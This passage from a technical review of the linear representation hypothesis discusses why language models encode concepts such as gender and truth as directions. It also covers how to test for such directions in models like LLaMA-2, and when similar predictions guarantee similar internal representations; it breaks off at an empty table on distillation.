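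The predictions do not determine the angle between context differences and token differences, but gradient descent would favour models in which the two point the same way. Jiang and colleagues also prove that if two concepts are unconnected in the Markov random field, and each concept's context and token directions coincide, then the two concepts' directions are perpendicular.

### What the simulations and LLaMA-2 show

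To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated random networks of three to seven binary concepts, with conditional probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. They hid some of the concept values and trained a model to predict the full set of values. For each concept, they measured the average cosine similarity among token differences, among context differences, and between the two.

| Number of concepts | Token differences | Context differences | Token against context |
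|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The concepts in these networks generally depended on one another, so independence can't explain the high cosines. However, whenever a concept's value was visible, all combinations that conflicted with it had zero probability, which is the situation that favours the gradient-descent explanation. The dependence was also weak, since a single link could shift the log-odds by at most 1.7.

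Every combination of concepts also had its own token, which is far from true of language. When Jiang and colleagues removed some combinations and contexts in a simulation with 12 concepts, the average cosine similarity was still 0.896 among token differences but only 0.551 among context differences. They suggest that the larger problem may have needed more training, or that the missing combinations may have introduced new zero probabilities that disturbed the alignment.

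The alignment was much weaker in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words and compared the change in the context vector with token differences. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.016, so the matching pairs stand out a little, but their vectors are still nearly perpendicular, at an angle of about 88 degrees. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weaker alignment to the complexity of language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension.

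The theorems also cover only a small part of training. They consider one concept at a time, with two contexts, whereas a real model learns many concepts at once. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which a model learns two concepts from too few different contexts, and the second concept's direction then depends on the value of the first. Lee and colleagues point out that the guarantees also apply only to the last layer.

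### Why alignment can stop short of perfect

Yang and colleagues study a simpler network whose entire training they can calculate. It has linear layers, two binary concepts and a squared-error loss, so nothing pushes the vectors towards infinity. The final cosine depends on how strongly match is present in the inputs and in the targets that the network learns to produce. Let ν_x be the squared length of the match part divided by that of the concept part in the inputs, and let ν_y be the same ratio in the targets. With one hidden layer, the cosine ends at

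(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If either the inputs or the targets contain no match, the cosine reaches 1. Inputs that give each of the four words its own coordinate have ν_x = 1, because all the words are equally far apart. With these inputs and ν_y = 0.25, the final cosine is 0.33 with one hidden layer and 0.55 with nine. More layers bring it closer to 0.6, the cosine in the targets.

The cosine can be higher during training than at the end. If the initial weights are very small and ν_x ν_y is below 1, the network learns the concept much earlier than it learns match. The cosine rises almost to 1 and can stay there for a long time before falling to its final value. Someone who measured it then could mistake this temporary value for a permanent property of the network.

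The formula does not apply directly to language models, which are not linear and don't use squared error. But it shows that gradient descent doesn't always make concept differences parallel. Yang and colleagues note that match can be substantial in next-token prediction, because the targets are words sampled from a distribution rather than clean labels for each concept.

### Hidden variables that help prediction

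Truth needs a different explanation because it has no counterfactual pair of tokens like *king* and *queen*. Almost any word can appear in a true or a false statement. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn to encode truth because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects a false statement can then better predict what follows.

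As evidence that false statements cluster together, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed 71,274 mentions of events in news articles, of which annotators had labelled about 2.1 per cent "certainly false". The probability that two mentions from the same article both had this label was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected by chance. However, the label means that the article presents the event as not having happened, so an accurate report about a cancelled concert could contain several such events. The figures therefore show that denied events cluster together, which is only weak evidence that false statements do.

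Ravfogel and colleagues then built artificial data in which the clustering is certain. Each example consists of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. The first pair thus shows whether to trust a memorised fact when predicting the last attribute. With many possible attributes, knowing whether the example is true lowers the average loss at that position by

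−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.69 when half of the examples are true, but only 0.056 when 99 per cent are.

A transformer with one attention layer, trained on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ at 0.99, memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of 128 examples and predicted the correct attribute even in false examples. A linear probe could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability after a false statement.

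The separation depends on normalisation, which rescales every vector to a fixed length. The attention layer adds contributions from the subject and the attribute, and these largely cancel if the attribute is correct. Suppose, for example, that the sum is (0, 1) for a true statement and (3, 1) or (−3, 1) for false ones. No linear probe can separate these vectors, because the true one lies halfway between the two false ones. Rescaling to length one leaves the true vector at (0, 1) but changes the false ones to (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.95, 0.32). A linear probe can now separate them by checking whether the second coordinate is above 0.6.

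Ravfogel and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified model. In the trained model, the probe did better than always guessing the more common class only after normalisation. The rescaling also helps prediction, because it increases the logit of the memorised answer after a true statement. The same two phases appeared in small transformers with two to nine layers, trained on English sentences that paired true statements with true ones and false with false.

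For a model trained on ordinary text, the evidence is less direct. Ravfogel and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B statements about the languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction to the vectors in one middle layer generally made it more likely again. Both results fit the explanation, but a model could also imitate the pattern of false statements without having learned from clustered falsehoods during training. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possibility among several.

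### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations attribute linearity to different parts of the process, and more than one could be right.

| Explanation | Role of the text | Role of the model and its training | What should weaken the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular log-odds | Each concept changes word probabilities independently of the others | The softmax turns differences in log probability into dot products | Text in which the effect of gender depends on royalty |
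| Gradient descent | Some contexts make one value of a concept almost impossible | The loss rewards ever larger log-odds, and the optimiser chooses the direction | Contexts that never come close to ruling a value out |
| Clustered truth | True and false statements occur in groups | Normalisation turns a difference in length into a linear one | False statements scattered at random, or no normalisation |

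Marconato and colleagues' theorem limits how much the optimiser can explain. If a model's predictions are exact and its vectors are varied enough, the predictions alone determine whether two token differences are parallel. The optimiser can therefore matter only for directions that do not affect predictions, or for probabilities that the model has not yet learned accurately. The probabilities of very unlikely words are an obvious example of the latter, and Jiang and colleagues' mechanism is strongest for these words.

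An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by training models on artificial text in which the log-odds of *king* against *queen* and of *man* against *woman* differ by a known amount, and no word has a probability near zero. If log-odds determine the geometry, V_match should have the size this difference requires, whichever optimiser is used. If gradient descent has its own effect, V_match should stay smaller than that for much of training, and its size should change with the optimiser or the initial weights.

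The angle between context differences and token differences is another test, because the predictions do not determine it. In the second of the two equivalent four-word models, the context difference for gender is at 45 degrees to the token difference. If separately trained models consistently have a much smaller angle, something in their training must cause it. The cosine of 0.042 in LLaMA-2 suggests that any such effect is weak in that model, at least for the sentence pairs that Jiang and colleagues used.

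The architecture also affects how linearly a concept is represented. Yang and colleagues removed the nonlinear function just before the final layer's vectors in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google. They tested 18 pairs of languages with 80 word pairs each, such as *man* and *hombre*. The vector differences between words and their translations became more parallel for all 18 language pairs, and probes became about one percentage point more accurate on average. The text and the trained weights stayed the same, so some of the departure from linearity must come from the nonlinear function.

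When Ravfogel and colleagues trained the transformer only on true examples, no truth direction formed. This result fits their explanation, but the experiment removed false statements altogether. A stricter control would keep the same share of false statements and make the truth of each statement independent of its neighbours. If a truth direction still formed, clustering could not be the reason.

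In models trained on ordinary text, how often a relation's terms occur together seems to affect whether the relation is represented linearly. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work is included in Lee and colleagues' survey, studied the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. This supports explanations based on text statistics, although models also tend to be less accurate on rare facts. Comparing common and rare relations on which a model is equally accurate would show whether frequency affects the geometry itself or only how much the model has learned.

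## Testing for a concept direction in a trained model

To find out whether a trained model has a direction for gender, a researcher can compare the vectors of words that differ in gender and little else. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a series of tests on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. With a control added at the end, the procedure for gender is:

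1. Collect counterfactual pairs, such as *king* and *queen* or *actor* and *actress*.
2. Subtract the token vectors in each pair and average the differences.
3. Leave out one pair at a time and check whether its difference points the same way as the average of the others.
4. Fit a linear probe, or use the average difference as one, and try it on new texts.
5. Add a gender vector to the context vector and see which next words become more likely.
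6. Repeat everything with random words or randomly assigned labels.

The control is essential because several of these steps give impressive results even for words that have nothing in common.

### Collecting and comparing the pairs

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts. Ten concern verbs, such as *accept* and *accepts*, and four are pairs of languages. The others include gender, plurals, capital letters, and countries and their capitals. Each concept has between 4 and 63 word pairs. Only single tokens have a token vector, so they had to leave out words like *princess*, which LLaMA-2 splits in two. They could not remove the noise from tokens that are also parts of other words, such as the French word *est*, which is also the start of *estuary*.

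A pair of words rarely isolates one concept, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes, for example, that *king* and *queen* also differ in their first letter and in their place in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs cancels these incidental differences, but not a difference that most of the pairs share, such as the *-ess* ending of *actress* and *waitress*.

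Leaving out the pair under test keeps its own difference from inflating its cosine with the average. If we average n unrelated differences of equal length in a space with thousands of dimensions, each has a cosine of about 1/√n with the average, or about 0.5 for four pairs, just because the average includes it. When we leave that pair out, the cosine falls to about zero.

For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out differences matched the average of the others much better than the differences between 100,000 random word pairs did. The relation between a thing and its part, such as *bus* and *seats*, failed, while the relation between a thing and its colour, such as *ant* and *black*, passed. One possible reason is that colour words are a separate category, while the parts of things are also things. The average difference equals the average colour vector minus the average thing vector, so it would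 stay the same if the colours were shuffled among the things, for example by pairing *ant* with *green*. Passing the test therefore shows that there is a direction from things to colours, but not that the model links each thing to its own colour.

For the same reason, matching *king* with *actress* and *actor* with *queen* leaves the average difference unchanged, so exchanging partners between pairs is not a useful control. A proper control swaps the order within randomly chosen pairs, so that some differences run from male to female and others from female to male.

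### Subspace, measurement and intervention

Park and colleagues distinguish three senses in which people call a concept linear. In the *subspace* sense, the differences within all the concept's word pairs point along one line. In the *measurement* sense, a linear probe can predict the concept from the context vector. In the *intervention* sense, adding a vector to the context vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

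The softmax connects the subspace and measurement senses. If *queen* minus *king* is a positive multiple α of a gender direction γ, then

log [p(queen|x) / p(king|x)] = α f(x)·γ

and the same γ works for every other pair, with its own α. The word direction is therefore a probe for whether the next word will be female. An ordinary probe can also pick up correlated concepts. If French texts were mostly about men, for example, a gender probe trained on those texts could partly detect French, whereas the word direction would not.

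To test whether a concept direction can measure a concept in context, Park and colleagues scored 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia along the direction from French to Spanish words. French contexts generally scored negative and Spanish ones positive, while the gender direction did not separate the languages. This evidence is fairly independent because the direction comes from the stored token vectors, whereas the network computes the context vectors.

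An intervention on gender requires a vector λ that has a positive dot product with the gender direction and a zero dot product with the direction of every concept *causally separable* from gender. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely, as gender and language do in *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, since a word cannot change from English into both languages at once.

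LLaMA-2's most likely next word after "Long live the" was *king*. When Park and colleagues added 0.2 times the gender vector, the most likely word became *queen*. With 0.4 times the vector, *king* was no longer in the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", adding 0.4 times the vector put *woman* first and *queen* second. Across 15 contexts, adding the vector raised the log-odds of *queen* against *king* but hardly affected those of *King* against *king*.

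These results are less independent than they look. Park and colleagues changed the context vector just before the softmax, so no later part of the network could respond to the change. In any context, adding t times λ raises the log-odds of *queen* against *king* by t times λ·(g(queen) − g(king)). With the λ they chose, this dot product is the same quantity they had used to compare the word pairs, except that the pair under test is no longer left out. The new information is which words become most probable in the whole vocabulary.

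### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues needed an inner product to turn a word direction, which is a probe, into a steering vector. They chose a *causal inner product*, which is any inner product that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

Finding one directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. They instead assumed that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept tells us little about its value for a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for instance, hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man. This leaves a family of inner products with one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among them and took the simplest:

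⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v

where Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of all the token vectors. Using this formula is equivalent to whitening the token vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product.

In the second of the two equivalent four-word models, where gender and royalty are at an angle of 135 degrees, the token vectors give

Cov(g) = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], Cov(g)⁻¹ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

The causal inner product of the gender difference (2, −2) and the royalty difference (0, 2) is zero, as in the first model. Multiplying the gender probe (1, −1) by Cov(g)⁻¹ gives the correct steering vector, (1, 0). The covariance changes along with the coordinates, so all equivalent models that satisfy the diversity condition give the same answer.

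In LLaMA-2, most of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular to each other under the causal inner product. The exceptions were mainly pairs of related concepts, such as different verb forms, or languages and capitalisation (German capitalises all nouns). The ordinary dot product gave similar results in LLaMA-2, but in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, only the causal inner product showed this pattern. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still uses the causal inner product to measure how separable languages are.

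### Why right angles are weak evidence

Later work cast doubt on the interpretation of these right angles. Random directions are already nearly perpendicular, with typical cosines of about 0.016 in LLaMA-2 and 0.022 in Gemma-2B, and whitening pushes token vectors further apart. We would therefore expect a near-zero inner product between the gender and language directions even if neither meant anything.

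The relationships between similar concepts are more informative, but they too have a simpler possible explanation, which is that the directions are computed from some of the same words. For example, *accepts* − *accept* and *accepting* − *accept* both subtract the vector for *accept*, so they would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if all the token vectors were random and equally long. Shared French words could likewise link the English-to-French and French-to-German directions. Computing each direction from a separate set of words would rule out this explanation.

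The same problem affects an extension of the theory to concepts without an opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) represent "is an animal" as a vector. They represent a set of categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, as the corners of a polytope. In their theory, the step from the animal vector to the mammal vector is perpendicular to the animal vector. They tested this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, using Gemma and LLaMA-3.

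*Intricacies of Feature Geometry* ran the same code on five nonsense categories of about 100 random objects each and found the same right angles and polytopes. These patterns also appeared when random numbers replaced the trained token vectors. The directions for joy and sadness were perpendicular too, although one would expect opposite emotions to have opposite directions.

A made-up vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions shows why. Suppose whitening has made the six letter vectors perpendicular and of length one. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and call *a* a "lant", and represent each category by the average of its members. The dot product of the blegg vector with the step from blegg to lant is

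⅓(a + b + c)·[a − ⅓(a + b + c)] = ⅓ − ⅓ = 0

The hierarchy is perfectly perpendicular even though it is invented. Real models have more vocabulary tokens than dimensions, so the result is only approximate for them.

Even a comparison with random vectors can mislead. Lee and colleagues discuss a check that replaces the animal vector v with a random vector r. If the mammal vector m is perpendicular to r, then (m − r)·r equals minus the squared length of r. If m and r also have equal length, the cosine between m − r and r is −0.71, so arithmetic alone makes the random case look very different from the real one.

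Some of the hierarchical structure is nontrivial. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), held-out members of a category lay further along its direction than random or shuffled words. But the same pattern appeared in vectors built only from a theory of how often words occur together, so it does not require a special mechanism for hierarchies. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) replaces category vectors with regions. For example, "bird" is the region on the positive side of the boundaries for "has feathers" and "lays eggs". Regions make overlap and inclusion between concepts easier to define. However, GPT-4o supplied the labels for the test, so the results partly measure agreement between language models.

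### Multiplying difference vectors by probe weights

Liu and colleagues used the 27 concepts to test a consequence of their log-posterior theorem. They ran the words through a model and computed two vectors for each concept, the average difference between context vectors and the weight vector of a linear probe. They then calculated the cosine between every average difference and every probe's weight vector, which gave a 27-by-27 table. The theorem predicts that this table should be close to an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and smaller values elsewhere. The results for Pythia, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1 models matched this prediction.

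Most of this result does not depend on the theorem. When a logistic-regression probe starts from zero, its first training step points exactly along the average difference, whatever the labels are. With a few dozen pairs in thousands of dimensions, the probe often stays close to that direction. A probe for a nonsense concept would therefore also match the difference for that concept, if both came from the same pairs. Small off-diagonal values are also expected, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The prediction for those values is very weak, since the cosine between two vectors is below one unless they point the same way.

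Liu and colleagues addressed the first problem by computing the difference from half of the pairs and training the probe on the other half. The diagonal still stood out across different random splits and for eight new concepts, including positive versus negative words. When they trained the probe on shuffled labels, the match disappeared. Shuffling only the probe's labels would remove the match even if reusing the pairs had caused it, so the split is the more important control. The split result is good evidence that the pairs for a concept share a direction.

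The shared direction may still be weak in any single pair. If each difference had a cosine of only 0.3 with a common direction and were otherwise random, the averages of two separate sets of 25 differences would have a cosine of about 0.71, because averaging removes most of the noise. The split also doesn't fully separate the words if some recur. There are few basic colour words, so the same ones probably appear in both halves of the 50 pairs of things and colours.

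A decisive control would build nonsense concepts with the same numbers of pairs, allow no word to appear in both halves, and compute both the difference and the probe from the nonsense labels. The diagonal should be far higher for real concepts than for nonsense ones. To show that the direction represents gender rather than a word ending, the researchers could compute it from pairs like *actor* and *actress* and test it on pairs like *king* and *queen*. Reporting how much each difference changes each probe's score, instead of the cosines, would make the results independent of the coordinates.

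### Comparing sparse autoencoders with probes

Liu and colleagues also used the 27 probes to score four types of sparse autoencoder on last-layer vectors from Pythia models. The score was the correlation between each probe's estimate and the best-matching autoencoder feature. Two types allow a fixed number of active features, one for each word and the other on average over a batch. A third penalizes active features, with a penalty that changes during training, and the fourth, which Liu and colleagues proposed, also encourages features to vary together.

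| Type of sparse autoencoder | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number per word | 0.697 | 0.707 |
| Fixed number per batch | 0.686 | 0.704 |
| Changing penalty | 0.742 | 0.762 |
| Changing penalty with related features | 0.752 | 0.771 |

All four types stayed below 0.8 on average, even though picking the best feature inflates the scores, as it does for ConCA. Scores varied widely between concepts. Adverbs ending in *-ly* reached 0.94 on the larger model, while things and their parts never exceeded 0.53 on any model.

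Liu and colleagues conclude that sparsity alone may not be enough to separate concepts, but a low correlation can have several causes. The relation between things and their parts also failed Park and colleagues' test on LLaMA-2, so there may be no direction for an autoencoder to find. In other cases, a concept may be split across several features, or the probe may be a poor standard. Liu and colleagues found that changing the probe's regularisation made little difference, while unbalanced classes and wrong labels lowered the correlation slightly. Testing the probe on held-out pairs, then predicting its output from several features at once, would help distinguish these causes.

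### Concepts that are not single directions

Some concepts need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that Mistral 7B represents the days of the week as seven points around a circle and the months as twelve. To test whether positions between the points are also meaningful, they gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer-30 vectors onto the plane of the weekdays. The vectors for the "very early" phrases lay closer to the previous day, and those for the "very late" phrases lay closer to the next.

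The pair test would miss this structure. The seven steps from each day to the next go once around the heptagon and add up to zero, so there is no average direction. If we leave one step out, the average of the other six is in the opposite direction to it, with a cosine of −1. Yet two linear coordinates can describe the circle. Yao and colleagues therefore count it as a two-dimensional linear feature, which contradicts only the narrower claim that every concept is a single direction.

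It is less clear that the model treats the circle as continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines 49,678 natural excerpts that end in a weekday. A context could move a vector into the space between two days just by shifting the vectors for all seven days in the same direction. To separate this shift from movement around the circle, the study replaces the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracts the average of the seven resulting vectors. It describes the weekdays as spokes instead of points on a ring.

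Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) give a stronger counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units, which read a sequence one token at a time, to memorise and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, stored tokens at a different scale for each position rather than in a different direction, roughly as the number 4.73 stores the digits 4, 7 and 3. No linear function of that number gives the second digit, because one first has to subtract the 4. Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 units learned a separate linear subspace for each position, though Csordás and colleagues found that these too were compatible with coding by scale. The experiment shows that training can produce a nonlinear code when a network has few hidden units, but not that large language models use one for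 concepts such as gender.

A failed linear probe is not necessarily evidence of a nonlinear code either. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Nanda and colleagues (2023) of a small GPT trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent. Black and white take turns, so a piece's colour is an exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player is. Like *match* in the four-word model, the piece's colour cannot be read linearly from separate directions for the other two variables.

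Lee and colleagues conclude from this evidence that the linear representation hypothesis is usually stated too vaguely to test. The counterexamples refute the strong version, that networks represent all features as directions. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that networks represent some features this way, because its defenders can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose that researchers specify the model, layer, feature, data and allowed error for each claim, and whether they mean that a probe can find the feature or that the model uses it. They add that nobody has explained why experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which the theorems do not cover.

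### Diagnosing a failed or misleading test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Differences match the average only when it includes them | Too few pairs, or no common direction | Leave out the pair under test and collect more pairs |
| Shuffled pairs give the same direction as real ones | The shuffle exchanged partners, which leaves the average unchanged | Swap the order within randomly chosen pairs |
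| Held-out differences point away from the average | The concept is cyclic | Plot the vectors in two dimensions and look for a circle |
| Nonsense concepts are also perpendicular | High dimension and whitening | Test concepts that should be related, against random ones of the same size |
| Related concepts have similar directions | Their lists share words | Recompute the directions from lists with no word in common |
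| A probe matches the difference even with random labels | Both come from the same pairs | Use separate words for the difference and the probe |
| A direction works for *actor* and *actress* but not for *king* and *queen* | It represents a word ending | Include pairs with different spelling patterns |
| Steering changes unrelated concepts | The experimenter used probe weights as a steering vector, or the concepts interact | Steer with a difference between context vectors and measure every probe's score |
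| No autoencoder feature matches the probe | The concept is spread over several features or has no direction | Test the probe on held-out pairs, then predict its output from several features |
| A linear probe fails | The definition of the concept is unsuitable, or the code is nonlinear | Try other definitions, then compare with a nonlinear probe on held-out data |

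## Checking whether the guarantee survives finite training

The linear identifiability theorem applies to two models with exactly the same predictions, and no two separately trained language models have these. To use the theorem on trained models, we need an approximate version, in which nearly equal predictions imply that the models' vectors are nearly linearly related. Whether such a version holds depends on how we measure the difference between predictions, and it does not hold for KL divergence, the measure that ordinary training reduces.

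### What no trained model satisfies

The theory assumes unlimited text. In a real training set, most long passages occur only once, so each has only one continuation. A model that fitted the training text perfectly would give that continuation a probability of one, even where a writer could have continued in many ways.

The theory also assumes that the model has enough capacity. In the setting of Marconato and colleagues, only the vector length d limits capacity. Suppose we write the true log-odds as a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. A model can reproduce the table only if the table's rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d. The four-word model, for example, cannot represent the sentence about the prize that went to either the king or the woman, because two dimensions are too few.

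Training must then find the best possible weights, and nobody can check that it has. For text, the best weights may not exist. A softmax gives every string of tokens some probability, including the many strings that have zero probability in real text, so the loss can approach its lower limit without reaching it.

Finally, the two models must make equal predictions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how far real models are from this. They used five training runs at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with runs of the same size differing only in the random seed. They computed the average KL divergence between runs on 4,662 tokens of held-out text.

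The runs became more alike between training steps 16 and 256, while they were learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and about 2,000, as the models began to use context, the runs became less alike, even though every model's loss kept falling. After that they slowly converged again, and the larger models converged faster. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. A falling loss therefore does not show that separately trained models are approaching the same predictions.

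### How KL divergence can vanish while the vectors disagree

The four-word model shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of context, each with one clear next word, and each context vector equals the token vector of that word. We make a second model by swapping the token vectors of *queen* and *woman*, and swapping their context vectors too. Then we multiply all token vectors in both models by the same number, s.

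| s | Probability of the expected word, both models | KL divergence between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.776 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 |

As s grows, both models put nearly all their probability on the same word, and the KL divergence between them goes to zero. They rank only the unlikely words differently. When *king* is the likely next word, the first model gives *woman* the lowest probability, while the second gives it to *queen*. KL divergence weights each difference by the word's probability, so this difference soon adds almost nothing to the total.

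The context vectors don't depend on s, and no linear map relates the two sets. Such a map would have to leave (1, 1) and (1, −1), the vectors for *king* and *man*, unchanged, but then it would leave every other vector unchanged too and could not swap the remaining two. In the second model, the first coordinate is still gender, but the second gives *match* instead of royalty. No linear probe can read royalty there because *king* and *queen* now lie at opposite corners of the square.

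Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that such pairs exist for any vector dimension d if there are at least d + 1 tokens. Their main construction also permutes the token vectors and moves the context vectors along with them. The table shows results from their simulation as the token vectors get longer. The last column is a distance they define, explained below.

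| Length of token vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.3169 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.3178 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1.3175 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude, but the mean canonical correlation stays near zero, so the two sets of vectors have almost no linear relationship.

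As a corollary, if every input in a data set has only one correct output, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss even if their vectors are far from linearly related. Training text is close to this case because long passages rarely repeat. But language models do not get near zero loss on new text, because the next word is often uncertain. Where *king* and *queen* are both plausible, getting the ratio of their probabilities wrong increases the loss, so training does constrain their log-odds. Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible, which leaves the log-odds of all the others weakly constrained.

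They also found something similar in practice. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using vectors of only two numbers. In one run the images of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in another between those of automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, so their predictions differed considerably despite their similar losses. The runs therefore don't show that models with nearly equal predictions can have different vectors. The evidence for that is still the proof and the simulation.

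### Distances that do give a guarantee

An approximate theorem needs a distance that also counts disagreements about unlikely tokens. The log-likelihood variance distance does this by comparing log probabilities without weighting them by probability. Nielsen and colleagues divide each token's log probability by the standard deviation, across contexts, of that token's log-odds against a reference token. They do this for both models, subtract one result from the other, and measure how much the difference varies across contexts. The distance is essentially the largest such variation, including a matching calculation that swaps the roles of tokens and contexts.

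If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' vectors is at most 2dε, where d is the vectors' dimension and a dissimilarity of 0 means that they match up to a restricted kind of linear map. Since the dissimilarity never exceeds 1, this bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), which is about 0.0001 for 4,096-dimensional vectors. For the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the distance had to be below 0.25 but was about 1.55.

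The distance can still be useful for comparing models. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane, with 20 random seeds for each width from 16 to 256 units, and kept those with over 90 per cent accuracy. Wider networks made predictions closer to one another by this distance, and their vectors were also more similar. This agrees with what Roeder and colleagues observed in larger models. The theorem does not explain why width helps, so the cause probably lies in how wide networks train.

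The 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues uses a simpler measure, the logit distance. First shift each model's token vectors so that they average to zero, which changes no probability. Let u(x, y) and u′(x, y) be the two models' logits after this shift. The squared logit distance is

D² = E_x Σ_y [u(x, y) − u′(x, y)]²

where E_x is the average over contexts. Every token counts equally, however unlikely it is. The guarantee for the context vectors is

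mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the direction where they vary least, among the d directions available to them. If D² is a tenth of dμ, for example, the correlation is at least 0.9.

In the four-word example, D² and dμ are both 8s², so the guaranteed correlation is zero at every scale. The true correlation is 0.5 because the models share gender but not royalty. Longer token vectors make the KL divergence vanish but do not affect this comparison.

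Another theorem applies to single concepts. If a linear probe gives a concept's exact probabilities in the first model, the best linear probe in the second model differs from it by a KL divergence of at most ½‖A‖²D². Here A contains the weights needed to write the probe as a combination of token vectors, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Gender needs only small weights, because *king* minus *queen* already points in roughly the right direction. A concept with no obvious words might need much larger weights, which would weaken the guarantee.

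### Why a small KL divergence guarantees so little

A small logit distance implies a small KL divergence, because D² is at least twice the divergence. The reverse holds only if neither model ever gives a token a probability below some τ, which must itself be less than a third. In that case

D² ≤ (4 log(τ)² / τ) × KL

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least about 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 would then guarantee only that D² is at most about 230,000.

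Even this is far too optimistic, because the smallest probability equals 0.00002 only if all tokens are equally likely. If the smallest probability τ is instead one in ten billion, two logits for the same token can differ by at most 2|log τ|, or about 46, so D² cannot exceed 4 log(τ)² times the number of tokens, whatever the KL divergence is. The inequality improves on this limit only when the KL divergence is below 50,000 × τ, which is 0.000005. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that the dependence on τ cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

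We can use the logit distance to support a claim that two models agree, but not that either has recovered the true probabilities. If a word is impossible in some context, its true log probability is minus infinity, so every softmax model is infinitely far from the true distribution.

### What distillation loses

Distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's predictions, directly tests these results. Developers usually train the student to reduce the KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues compared this with training on absolute or squared differences between logits.

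Their most relevant experiment used artificial images of 33 species of bird. The generator gave each image one of 33 possible alterations, each changing a single attribute such as crest colour. The teacher learned both species and attributes, using vectors of ten numbers. The students received only the teacher's predictions about species. The experimenters then tested whether a linear classifier could read the attribute from each student's vectors.

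| Model | Accuracy on species | Accuracy on attribute | KL divergence from teacher | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
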